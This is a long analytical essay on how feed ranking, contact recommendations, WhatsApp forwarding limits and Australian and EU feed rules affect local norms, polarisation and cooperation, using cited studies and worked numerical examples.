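Sceptics can cite consistent findings. Removing ranking or reshares for three months did not change political attitudes, and neither did turning off X's algorithm for seven weeks. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. That study is weaker evidence about norms because it concerns facts, which people can check, but it does count against the idea that people absorb whatever they see in their feeds.

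Acerbi adds that people who are uncivil in political discussions tend to be uncivil elsewhere too. He cites research on Reddit which found that polarisation there grew mainly because polarised people arrived, not because existing members changed. That would not mean that the old members' norm had eroded.

Clementson (2026) replies in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that such trials measure only how the feed affects the person looking at it. Ranking also rewards some messages, and people who post learn from this what spreads, so the posts available to everyone change over time. Milli and colleagues had made the same point about the 2020 chronological-feed trial.

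A trial that changes only a few members' feeds would miss the effect of ranking on what people write. Suppose that years of ranking have led a forum's 1,000 members to be more hostile, so that 15% of posts are hostile instead of 5%. With r at 5, the formula for a feed's hostile share gives about 47% for a ranked feed. Researchers then give ten members a chronological feed, which lowers their figure to 15%. They would not observe the 5% that a chronological feed would contain if ranking had not changed what people write. The other 990 members go on posting as before, so both the ten and their comparison group still read posts by people whose habits the ranking has shaped.

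The argument is a sound criticism of the trials, but it isn't evidence that norms have changed. Without further evidence, it could be used to dismiss any null result. The effect on a whole community might even be smaller than the effect on individuals. If everyone in a forum sees a sudden rise in quarrels, members can complain to each other and agree on a rule against them, whereas one person with an unusual feed has nobody to discuss the change with.

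Parts of Clementson's argument have support. Brady and colleagues' work on outrage and the research on users who go viral both suggest that people repeat what earns them attention. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a theoretical model in which users' behaviour and the ranking feed back on each other, so that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. There is no demonstration, however, that ranking changes the conduct of a real community. The study of VK compared whole cities, so it would have detected behaviour spreading through a community, but it measured the effect of an entire platform's arrival.

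### A trial that assigns whole communities

A platform could settle the question by changing the feed for entire communities at random. Suppose it chose 400 forums that had always shown the newest threads first, and ranked threads by predicted engagement for a different share of members in each of four groups:

| Group of 100 forums | Members who get the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 10% |
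| C | 50% |
| D | All |

If ranking affects only the person who sees it, members with the ranked feed should behave the same way in groups B and D. If ranking also affects members by changing what others post, they should behave differently in D, where everyone's posts have changed. Members of C who still see the newest threads first would be especially informative because their own feed has no ranking. If they report fewer fixes than members of A, the likely reason is the behavior of the people around them.

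The platform would need to follow the same established members, so that it didn't mistake an influx of newcomers for erosion of the norm. It could count how often these members report a fix, and ask them how many of the last 100 people who received help they think reported back. Comparing their guesses with the real number would show whether ranking had changed the norm, the members' impression of it, or both. The platform could also ask members privately whether they approve of the norm and whether they expect others to object when someone breaks it, since both are part of what makes it a norm.

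Such a trial has to be large, because members of one forum influence each other and so provide less information than the same number of strangers:

effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (people per forum − 1) × correlation within forums)

With 50 members from each forum and a correlation of 0.05, the 5,000 people in each group count as about 1,450 independent people. If 80% of them normally report their fixes, comparing two groups would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, they would count as only about 460, and the trial could reliably detect only a fall of at least seven or eight points.

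The trial should also run for a year or more, since members need time to learn what the ranking rewards. Every forum should then return to its old feed to show whether the old habits come back. The findings of Gauthier and colleagues are why the trial should start with forums that have never had ranking. A trial that only switched ranking off might show no change even if switching it on had done damage years earlier.

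People who belong to several forums would carry habits between the groups and make them look more alike. The platform could choose forums with few members in common, but the results might then apply mainly to unusually self-contained communities. Consent is harder still, because someone who declines a new feed is still affected by neighbours who have accepted one. Moderators and members would at least need to agree in advance and have the right to stop the trial, which should exclude forums where people seek help in a crisis.

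Platforms often introduce new feeds gradually, which lets them test the effects. If Reddit had randomly chosen which subreddits its "For You" feed could recommend to outsiders in the first year, it could have measured how a steady flow of outsiders affects established members.

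## Recommending nearby or distant contacts

Platforms also suggest people to follow or befriend, which changes the network itself. Gauthier and colleagues found that such changes can last after people leave X's algorithmic feed.

A platform can suggest friends of friends or people much further away in the network. Simulations differ on which divides people more, largely because they use different measures of division. Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on how the suggested people behave, whatever their distance. In a large experiment on LinkedIn, people changed jobs most readily through fairly distant contacts who still shared some acquaintances with them.

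### Two suggestions for Ana

In the drawing of six people, the tie between Carla and Dev joins Ana's triangle to Finn's, and the clustering coefficient is about 0.78. A platform that suggests friends of friends would suggest Dev to Ana, because Carla knows them both. If Ana adds him, the coefficient stays at 0.78. If the platform instead suggests Finn, who has no contacts in common with Ana, and she adds him, the coefficient falls to 0.56.

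Adding Dev also strengthens the connection between the two triangles. If Ana and Carla both stop reporting their fixes, Dev now sees two people stop instead of one, which matters because a complex contagion usually spreads to people who see more than one contact adopt the behaviour. Recommending nearby contacts can therefore expose a group to its neighbours' behaviour as well as insulate it.

### Friends of friends who agree

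*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) compares nearby and distant suggestions in an adaptive voter model, a simulation in which people change both their opinions and their contacts. Half of the 100 people start with one opinion and half with another. At each step, a randomly chosen person has probability p of swapping one of their contacts for someone who shares their opinion. Otherwise, they copy the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. The simulation ends when opinions stop changing.

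In global rewiring, the new contact can be anyone who agrees. In local rewiring, the new contact must be a contact of a contact, as in the friend suggestions on Facebook or LinkedIn. If no such person agrees, nothing changes. The researchers ran each setting 500 times on random networks, highly clustered networks, and networks in which a few people have very many contacts.

When people never changed contacts, everyone ended up with the same opinion. Frequent global rewiring split the network into two camps of almost equal size. Local rewiring broke it into many small groups, each usually unanimous, and left far more people with no contacts. In the clustered network, the most common group size was about 8% of the population, or eight people, compared with about 18% and 37% in the other two networks.

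Suppose Ana prefers original spare parts and drops a contact who prefers cheap copies. Under global rewiring, her new contact may be anyone in the network who likes original parts, and many such choices join scattered supporters into one group. Under local rewiring, the new contact is already in her part of the network, which gradually becomes closed off from the rest.

Once a group has cut its last outside tie, no other group can change its opinion. If twelve equal groups each settled on an opinion by tossing a coin, the average split would be about 61% to 39%. A single connected group whose members keep copying each other would end at 100% to 0%.

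Veider and colleagues call a network polarised if both opinions survive and people mostly have contacts who agree with them. Polarisation is greatest when the opinions are evenly split and nobody has a contact who disagrees. By this measure, local rewiring increased final polarisation, especially in the clustered network. (Their conclusion describes the imbalance between the opinions as higher under local rewiring, but their results show that it was lower, which is what greater polarisation requires.)

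In the model, people's new contacts always agree with them, which could explain much of the division. The researchers therefore also ran versions in which new contacts agreed only 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Local rewiring still produced more separate groups and more polarisation than global rewiring, so a new contact's distance seems to matter as well as their opinion.

However, every new contact in the model replaces an old one, so somebody always loses a tie. A person who accepts a suggestion on LinkedIn keeps their other contacts, so real suggestions should cut off fewer people. The researchers have not yet fitted the model to data from a real network.

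### How distant contact can merge separate disputes

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), social scientist Petter Törnberg reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that digital media increase affective polarisation, or dislike and distrust between political camps, by bringing people into contact with others outside their local area, not by isolating them from opposing views.

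*Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, the university's announcement as reposted by India Education Diary, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Such regional differences work against the party divide. Törnberg adds in an interview, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022), that two people who vote for different parties may support the same football team. They are then sometimes on the same side, which helps them understand each other. If their choices of team, car and face mask all come to follow party lines, they are always opponents.

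Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, rebuilt Törnberg's model and added a disease. In Komuro's version, 1,000 people each belong permanently to one of two parties and hold opinions on five topics, which they can change. At each step, one person considers a set of others, some from among their own contacts and some from the whole population. The person picks one of them, strongly favouring those who are similar, and copies one opinion on which they differ. Similarity works as follows:

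similarity = (2 if they share a party + number of shared opinions) ÷ 7

chance of being picked ∝ similarity³²

Raising the score to the power of 32 makes people extremely selective. A member of the same party who shares two opinions scores 4/7, and an opponent who shares three scores 3/7. The party member is about 10,000 times as likely to be picked as that opponent. But an opponent who shares all five opinions scores 5/7, and is over 1,000 times as likely to be picked as the party member.

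People who interact only with their neighbours keep copying one another and become alike regardless of party, so a neighbour from the other party may share all five of their opinions. Strangers from across the population seldom share so many local views, so party becomes what they most reliably have in common, and people increasingly copy members of their own party.

Polarisation in this model is the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. Törnberg found that polarisation rose with the share of distant contact, provided people were selective enough. Komuro reports the same pattern with the disease added to the model.

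### Two towns that disagree about everything

In a hypothetical example, two towns are the same size, and each is split evenly between two parties. On every topic, people agree with everyone in their own town and disagree with everyone in the other town. Nobody has a contact in the other town.

Polarisation is zero by Törnberg's measure, because two people from the same party agree as often as two people from different parties. In either case, they agree completely if they live in the same town and not at all if they don't, so on average they agree half the time. But polarisation on any one topic is as high as it can be by Veider and colleagues' measure, because both opinions are equally common and nobody has a contact who disagrees.

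The two models therefore differ partly in how they define a divided society. This matters for local norms because a community with its own customs is much like one of these towns. If members of one repair forum always report their fixes and members of another never do, the difference would count as polarisation under Veider and colleagues' measure, though most people would just say the forums are different.

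The models also leave out different things. In Veider and colleagues' model, people have one opinion and no party, so separate disputes can't merge. In Törnberg's model, people's permanent ties are fixed, so the network can't break apart. A friend-of-a-friend system could split a network into small groups while a feed full of distant posts aligns those groups with national parties.

Distance may not be necessary for polarisation, either. In another model, *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) shows that polarisation can arise simply because people dislike the other side more than they like their own. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* reports that the people who live nearby predict Americans' votes better than online ties do. This doesn't show that neighbours change each other's votes,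 since people may choose to live among those who vote as they do.

The timing of distant contact may also matter. *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (2025) suggests that outside influence could prevent a community from reaching local agreement and leave its members aligned with communities elsewhere. A new forum may therefore be more vulnerable to outside influence than one with settled habits. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, found that a fragmented society did not readily recover when distant contact became harder again. If that is right, preserving local ties would do more good than restoring them later.

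### Suggesting cooperators or defectors

People in these models lose nothing by changing their opinions, whereas cooperating requires a sacrifice. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates recommendations among people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. People tend to copy contacts who earn more. They also try to replace contacts who defect, and a recommendation rule chooses the replacement.

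Carvalho's local rule suggests one of the defector's own contacts, while other rules choose from the whole population. The table shows results for 1,000 people, averaged over 30 runs.

| Who the rule suggests | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| A contact of the defector being dropped | 0% |
| Anyone, at random | 6% |
| A random cooperator | 52% |
| A random cooperator for 10% of people at first, the local rule for the rest | 36% |
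| A random cooperator for 10% of people at first, anyone for the rest | 47% |

In the last two rows, people could also copy the recommendation rule of a contact who earned more, and more than half ended up with the rule that suggested cooperators. Competition between recommenders could therefore help, but only if people can switch between them and tell who is doing better.

A rule that suggested only defectors drove simulated people towards defection, and they requested new contacts more often under it than under any other rule. This is a problem for a platform that measures success by use. People in the model want a new contact only when an existing one lets them down, so a recommender that surrounds them with cooperators soon gets fewer requests. Over whole runs, people replaced contacts about 71,000 times when suggestions were random and about 35,000 times when the rule suggested cooperators.

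Carvalho also tried suggesting cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors. Cooperation spread more slowly than with random suggestions, perhaps because defectors rarely met anyone whose success might persuade them to change. Carvalho did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be cautious about systems that recommend similar people to each other. Such systems might give well-behaved members a pleasant community while leaving everyone else to learn from one another.

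Wu, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by active information spreading*, worked out how strong a preference for cooperators has to be. In their model, people advertise themselves as contacts to anyone in the population who is looking for one. Let b be the benefit that a cooperator gives, c the cost of giving it, and r the strength of cooperators' advertising relative to defectors'. If people change contacts much more often than they change behaviour, cooperation takes over when the starting share of cooperators is above:

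share needed = c ÷ ((b − c) × (r − 1))

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators need to start as 25% of the population if their advertising is three times as strong as defectors', and 50% if it is twice as strong. If it is at most 1.5 times as strong, no starting share is enough. Cooperation also fails if people ignore the advertising half the time and choose at random, even when cooperators advertise three times as strongly.

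A platform could give cooperators an advantage by showing them to users more often. In Spencer's model, cooperation weakened when random distant ties replaced local ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that ties to people anywhere can sustain cooperation if something steers people towards cooperators. The main difficulty is identifying cooperators, because defectors can advertise themselves too and may lie.

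A recommendation from a trusted contact might help with this. *Coevolution of relationship-driven cooperation under recommendation protocol on multiplex networks* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) models relationships that grow stronger when both people cooperate and weaker when both defect. People can introduce their closest contact to others they know well. These introductions can raise cooperation, while more randomness in who meets whom may reduce it. Carvalho's local rule also connects friends of friends but fails to help. It chooses the new person from a defector's contacts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' model a close contact makes the introduction. But Yue and colleagues count strong relationships as part of a person's success, which favours cooperators from the start.

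### When anyone's post can reach anyone

Suggestions about whom to follow matter less if a feed can show people anyone's posts. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) separates who can reach whom from how a feed ranks posts. It simulates four platform structures and, on each, compares a feed that puts the newest messages first with one that puts the most reshared first.

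Each simulation had 10,000 users or, for the Facebook-like structure, 9,000 users and 1,000 pages. Each user's feed held up to ten messages. At every step, one user became active and had a 45% chance of posting. Users who didn't post had a 25% chance of looking through their feed for something to reshare. Messages had a quality between −1 and +1, and users reshared only those above their own standard. Each combination ran ten times, for 10,000 steps each time.

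| Structure | Messages that anyone saw (newest first → most reshared first) | Average quality of what people saw (newest first → most reshared first) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, like Reddit | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.364 → 0.364 |
| Friends, groups and pages, like Facebook | 8.8% → 5.0% | 0.409 → 0.481 |
| Followers, like Twitter | 7.5% → 3.5% | 0.423 → 0.482 |
| Everyone connected, like TikTok | 16.9% → 0.2% | 0.382 → 0.032 |

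When everyone was connected to everyone else, the first few messages that people reshared filled all the feeds and kept later ones out. Average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs, depending on which messages happened to spread first. On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures, messages had to meet several people's standards before they became popular, so ranking by reshares raised quality slightly.

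Saeed and colleagues conclude that structure has more effect than ranking. The result for the fully connected platform supports this well, but the finding that ranking makes no difference to separate groups is much weaker. The simulation had only 2,000 memberships for 10,000 users, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group, and most feeds would have had little to rank. Each user also became active only about once on average.

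The real Reddit also had a shared front page that sent crowds of outsiders into its groups, so they weren't isolated. The simulation is therefore better read as evidence about forums without such a feed. Its results concern the quality of messages, which is weak evidence of whether people follow a norm.

### Two billion new connections on LinkedIn

Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties are especially useful for finding work. Close friends tend to hear about the same jobs, while acquaintances hear about different ones. Later studies of very large networks seemed to contradict this, because people more often joined companies where they had strong ties. But people with strong ties have many contacts in common, so they may have similar careers whether or not they help each other.

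According to Wang and Uzzi (2022), nobody had tested the theory causally until Rajkumar and colleagues traced more than 20 million LinkedIn users. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" list ranks possible contacts by how likely the user is to invite them, how likely they are to accept, and how much the two would then interact. LinkedIn randomly gave users different versions of this ranking, some of which led people to form more weak ties than others. The researchers could therefore compare groups that otherwise differed only by chance.

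An experiment in 2015 covered over 4 million people, who formed 19 million new connections. Experiments in 2019 covered more than 16 million people, who formed about 2 billion. The researchers measured tie strength by how many contacts two people shared before they connected and, separately, by how often they messaged each other afterwards. They counted a job move as coming through a tie when someone joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact joined and at least a year after the two connected.

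The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. Ties with the fewest messages led to the most job moves, and those with the most messages led to the fewest. Without the random assignment, the same data would have made stronger ties look better.

A tie with ten shared contacts is still fairly weak. If two people have 100 contacts each and share ten, the overlap is only about 5% of all the people they know between them. But such a tie isn't a long tie, so the experiment supports suggesting friends of friends from beyond a person's close circle more than it supports suggesting complete strangers.

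Weak ties also led people to apply for more jobs. They did better than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software or suit remote work, and worse in industries that use less software and fewer robots. A platform that recommended distant contacts to everyone might therefore help programmers more than bricklayers.

The random assignment makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but it can't show whether a contact helped any particular person who joined that contact's company. The people who saw the suggestions were also somewhat younger and more active in looking for work than other LinkedIn members. The experiment doesn't show that weak ties create jobs, because when one person gets a job through a new contact, somebody else may miss out on it.

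The researchers also found no considerable change in how much people posted, commented and messaged. So new contacts can bring opportunities without making people noticeably more or less active. These counts don't show whether people behaved differently towards their old contacts.

### Greg, Hana or Ivo

Suppose a town's repair forum can suggest one new contact to Ana, who already has 100. Greg shares 40 of them, Hana shares eight and Ivo shares none.

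Recommending Greg probably protects the forum's norms best. If Ana takes his advice and disappears, 40 people who know them both may hear about it, and in David-Barrett's model this kind of gossip makes cheating unprofitable. But Greg is likely to hear about the same jobs as Ana. If the forum keeps suggesting people like him to members who already agree with them, it may also split into small groups whose members all agree.

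Ivo could bring Ana news that nobody around her has. However, nobody she knows can vouch for him, and if a political party is all they have in common, connecting them may help turn the town's separate disputes into one. Hana looks like a reasonable compromise, since eight shared contacts can carry some gossip and the rest of her contacts are new to Ana. But this conclusion combines simulations of cooperation and opinion with an experiment on jobs. A platform would have to measure all three in the same network to know whether the compromise works.

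The benefits and harms also fall on different people. If Ana finds work through Hana or Ivo, she benefits, but the forum is worse off if she then has less time to notice who has stopped reporting fixes. A woman whose village forbids her to travel alone may benefit most from a distant contact like Ivo, because everyone closer to her may be enforcing the rule.

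## Limits on forwarding and chronological feeds by default

Platforms can also slow the spread of posts without suggesting new contacts or deciding which posts are harmful. Between 2018 and 2020, WhatsApp limited how many chats a person could forward a message to at once, and reported that the strictest limit cut forwarding of the most widely forwarded messages by 70%. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament voted to let the government require platforms to offer a feed drawn only from accounts the user follows. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Forwarding limits reduce resharing, while the feed rules reduce recommendation or change how it works, so neither can replace the other. Both can also hold back posts that people need.

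### Rumours that spread without a ranked feed

In 2017 and 2018, rumours of child-kidnapping gangs spread across India, many through WhatsApp. The data journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 people killed in 69 mob attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018. On 1 July 2018, a crowd in the village of Rainpada, in Maharashtra, beat five men to death. The men belonged to a nomadic community and were strangers there. One widely shared clip, which seemed to show a man on a motorbike snatching a child, came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign. Somebody had cut off the ending, in which the riders bring the child back.

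WhatsApp had no ranked feed for these messages. A rumour spread only when somebody chose to forward it, and each copy came from a contact or a fellow group member. Content can therefore go viral, and perhaps contribute to killings, without a recommendation algorithm.

The case also casts some doubt on the idea that close ties protect a community. Someone in a family group, a village group and a work group might receive the same clip from all three, and Centola and Macy think this kind of reinforcement makes a strange story convincing. Rumours also travelled by word of mouth, so we can't tell from the number of deaths how many people would have lived if WhatsApp had acted sooner.

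### From 250 chats to one

Before July 2018, a user could forward a message to about 250 chats at once. WhatsApp then tightened the rules in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | A "Forwarded" label, and a limit of 5 chats at once in India and 20 elsewhere |
| January 2019 | A limit of 5 chats at once worldwide |
| August 2019 | A double-arrow label for messages that people had forwarded many times |
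| April 2020 | A limit of 1 chat at once for those messages |

WhatsApp puts the double arrow on a message when it is at least five forwards away from its original sender, regardless of how many copies exist. WhatsApp can apply all of the limits without reading messages, which it encrypts so that only the people in a chat can read them.

The limits work mainly by making mass forwarding tedious, and they are easy to get around. A person can forward a message to five chats and then to five more, or copy the text into a new message, which has no "forwarded" label.

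WhatsApp said that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. In late April 2020, a few weeks after it introduced the one-chat limit, it said that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. If everyone who used to forward such a message to five chats now sent it to one, the number would immediately fall by 80%, then fall further because fewer people would receive the message and be able to pass it on. Sending to fewer chats at a time could therefore explain the whole reported fall, even if people were just as keen to share.

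The 70% is the company's own figure, and it covers jokes, prayers and health advice as well as rumours. The count would not have included text that people copied and pasted. The figure is good evidence that a small obstacle can greatly reduce long chains of forwarding, but it doesn't show that fewer people believed rumours or attacked anyone.

### Ten recipients and a forwarding limit

Suppose that ten people receive a message, that each has a 30% chance of forwarding it, and that those who do so send it to as many people as the limit allows:

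new recipients per recipient = chance of forwarding × people each forwarder reaches

With a limit of five, each recipient produces 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 new recipients on average. The first ten lead to 15 more, then about 23, then 34, and the numbers keep growing. With a limit of one, each recipient produces only 0.3 new recipients on average. The first ten lead to three more, then about one, and the chain soon ends, having reached about 14 people in all.

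| Limit | New recipients per recipient | Next round | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 60 | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 1.5 | 15 | Usually keeps growing |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | About 100 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | About 14 |

When few people have the message, chance affects whether it keeps spreading. With a limit of five, there is still about a 10% chance that all ten chains die out.

The number to watch is one new recipient per recipient. A limit that leaves the figure above one only delays the message. With a limit of 20, it takes seven rounds before a single round brings a million new recipients, compared with 29 rounds for a limit of five. If each round takes six hours, that is the difference between about two days and just over a week. (The formula assumes that every recipient is new. In a close-knit network, some of the five would already have the message, so it would spread more slowly.)

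*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion by combining an epidemiological model with WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. WhatsApp's limits could delay a message significantly, but they couldn't stop highly viral misinformation from spreading through public groups. In this type of model, people who start spreading something never stop, so it is probably better at estimating delay than at showing when a rumour would die out. The study also predates the one-chat limit.

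Messages can still spread widely under the one-chat limit because a single chat can be a group with many members. WhatsApp groups could hold up to 256 people at the time. If groups have 100 members and 2% of the people who see a message forward it to one other group, each recipient leads to two new recipients on average. The limit reliably stops a chain only when people forward to individuals.

A delay helps if somebody uses the time, for instance if the police reach a village before the clip does. More time may not be enough for fact-checkers, because Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that people in public groups in Brazil and India kept sharing misinformation after popular fact-checking agencies had debunked it. They propose a way for WhatsApp to flag such content without breaking the encryption.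 Flagging might work better than forwarding limits against known falsehoods, but unlike those limits, it requires somebody to decide what is false.

### Accuracy and the length of the chain

In *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth of social networks* (2022), the economists Matthew Jackson, Suraj Malladi and David McAdams give another reason to limit forwarding. People alter messages as they pass them on, by accident or on purpose, so a message is less reliable the more times it has been relayed. A platform can limit depth, meaning how many times people can relay a message, or breadth, meaning how many others each person sends it to. Either limit increases the share of messages people receive that have been relayed only a few times. The economists favour a limit on depth, with a limit on breadth as the next best choice.

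In a simple version, each sending has a chance *m* of turning a true message false, or a false one true. After *t* sendings:

chance that a true message is still true = (1 + (1 − 2m)^t) ÷ 2

If *m* is 10%, the chance is 90% after one sending, 82% after two and about 66% after five. Combining this with the earlier example shows what each limit does over five rounds, counting the original ten recipients as the first:

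| Limit | People reached | Share who receive a true version | True copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people each | 132 | 73% | 96 |
| One person each | 14 | 87% | 12 |
| Five people each, but only two rounds | 25 | 85% | 21 |

The depth limit gives almost the same accuracy as the one-person limit and lets messages reach more people. WhatsApp's 2020 rule combines depth and breadth by restricting how many chats a message can be forwarded to at once after it has passed through a long chain of forwards.

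Accuracy rises in this example only because far fewer people hear anything. That trade-off is good for someone deciding whether to believe a message on their phone, but bad for a flood warning, which should reach as many people as possible. A short chain also preserves a false message as accurately as a true one. The argument therefore applies quite well to the kidnapping clip, which somebody altered along the way, but much less to a rumour that was false from the start.

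### What Australia's Parliament voted for

The September draft of the Australian law would largely exclude private forwarding. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) requires no action on lawful private communications between consenting adults. The government's promise about feeds concerns recommendation rather than forwarding.

The Prime Minister of Australia's media release *My feed, My Way* (8 September 2026) sets out a government proposal for platforms to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. Users could keep personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be open to people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from having social media accounts.

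The communications minister, Anika Wells, rejected a system in which users get recommendations only if they opt in (Rintoul, *Social media laws*). Under the plan, a pop-up would offer both feeds instead. The release doesn't mention chronological order, so a platform might be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. Some coverage, such as *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), nevertheless described the plan as a chronological default.

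Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*), but nobody's feed changed that day. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the minister power to make rules about which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The government was still consulting on those rules in late November, and the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition. The German broadcaster DW named Facebook, TikTok and Instagram as platforms the draft would cover, but the rules will determine which services are included.

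The opposition Liberal Party of Australia objected that the draft didn't guarantee the choice the government promised, because it left the details to the minister. This is a fair description. The draft only allows the minister to require "user empowerment tools" from specified services, so the promised choice depends on the government making the rules.

The rules will also have to define a recommendation carefully. In the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account and show it to that user. Read literally, this definition covers a feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account.

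The minister's power to require tools for managing design features could also apply beyond feeds, because the draft's definition of a design feature includes any display of how many people have viewed or engaged with a user's posts. An option to hide those counts might weaken the rewards for outrage that Brady and colleagues studied.

Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an "enduring" choice. Making the choice last may matter as much as the pop-up, because many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but a person who has to find it at every visit will often end up reading recommendations. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to GeekRadar.

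### The European Union's option without profiling

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The platform can keep the profiled version as the default.

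A feed without profiling can still be full of strangers' videos. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* notes that TikTok said in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos. TikTok described its chronological feeds of friends and followed accounts separately. Someone who turned off personalisation to see more of their own community might see less of it, because popular global videos would replace clips chosen to match their local interests.

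Users in Europe have also had trouble staying on the feed they chose. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the feed based on profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users of both apps on the feed without profiling once they had chosen it.

| Feed | Posts by strangers | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recommended feed | Yes | Predicted engagement |
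| TikTok's European feed without personalisation | Yes, popular ones | Not tailored to the user |
| Australia's alternative, as proposed | Probably only through reshares | Platform's choice, unless the rules set it |
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | Only through reshares | Newest first |

The European rule changes how a platform picks strangers' posts, while the Australian one would remove most of those posts from the feed. The Australian approach is closer to what a community worried about its norms would want, provided its members follow each other.

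### What a newest-first feed leaves in place

A chronological feed removes the ranking, so an argument no longer moves up the feed because it draws replies. But a stranger's post still appears whenever a followed account reshares it. The Indian rumours spread entirely through forwarding, which a chronological feed would do nothing to stop. Researchers tested removing reshares in a separate trial during the 2020 election.

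Newest-first order also favours whoever posts most. Suppose Ana follows 70 members of her repair forum, who each post once a week, and two national news accounts that each post 45 times a day. On an average day, the forum members write 10 posts and the news accounts write 90. If Ana reads the latest 20, about two come from the forum. A limit of five posts a day from any one account would leave her with 20 posts, half of them from the forum. Like WhatsApp's limits, this would limit distribution without judging content, and it would help local posts more than chronological order does.

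The two news accounts also show that people follow some distant accounts by choice. They may have discovered others through recommendations long ago, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people tend to keep following such accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed.

Letting each member choose a feed will also leave much of a community on the ranked one. If a quarter of a forum's 300 regulars chose the chronological feed, those 75 would still read posts by 225 members who learn from a ranked feed what gets attention.

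### Slower warnings and fewer newcomers

Because a forwarding limit applies regardless of content, it slows a true warning as much as a false one. WhatsApp's strictest limit applies only after several forwards, so a message can spread before the limit takes effect. If 80% of recipients forward an urgent flood warning to five people each, ten recipients become about 3,400 over five rounds. A frightening rumour that people are just as eager to share would spread as far. To treat the two differently, a service would have to identify official warnings, which would require the judgments about content that a forwarding limit avoids.

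Chronological feeds have a different weakness in an emergency. People who don't follow the fire service see its warning only if somebody reshares it, whereas a recommendation system could show it to everyone nearby. For followers, a chronological feed works better because it puts a new warning at the top, which a ranked feed may fail to do for hours.

Small communities may suffer more when fewer people discover them. A repair forum that loses 2% of its regulars each month and gains six new ones settles at 300 regulars. If half the newcomers found it through recommendations and those stopped, it would shrink towards 150. Some people would still find the forum through a search engine, but probably not those who didn't know such forums existed. The Liberal Party makes a similar point about small businesses that rely on recommendations to find customers. Many Reddit users feared the same loss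 when the site removed r/all.

Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement falls with chronological feeds, even among people who claim to prefer them, and asks whether less scrolling would be a bad thing. It could be bad for a community that meets on the platform, because members who visit less will see fewer of each other's posts and have fewer chances to notice that somebody never reported the fix.

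Following-only feeds also favour accounts that already have an audience. A national broadcaster with two million followers keeps them all, while a new allotment society starts with none and has to find them outside the feed. A rule meant to bring people back to their own communities could therefore give large, distant accounts an advantage over small local ones.

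## Networks and rankings organised around communities

Platforms can also organise around communities, either by giving each town its own forum or by ranking posts according to how a whole community receives them. Members who responded to a survey about Front Porch Forum, a network of town forums in Vermont, rated it well above Facebook and Nextdoor. But Nextdoor is local too, so drawing a boundary around a neighbourhood is not enough. Rankings built around communities are still mostly proposals or tests on old data. They might show people more accurately what those around them accept, but someone would have to decide who belongs to a community and who speaks for it.

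### A forum for every town

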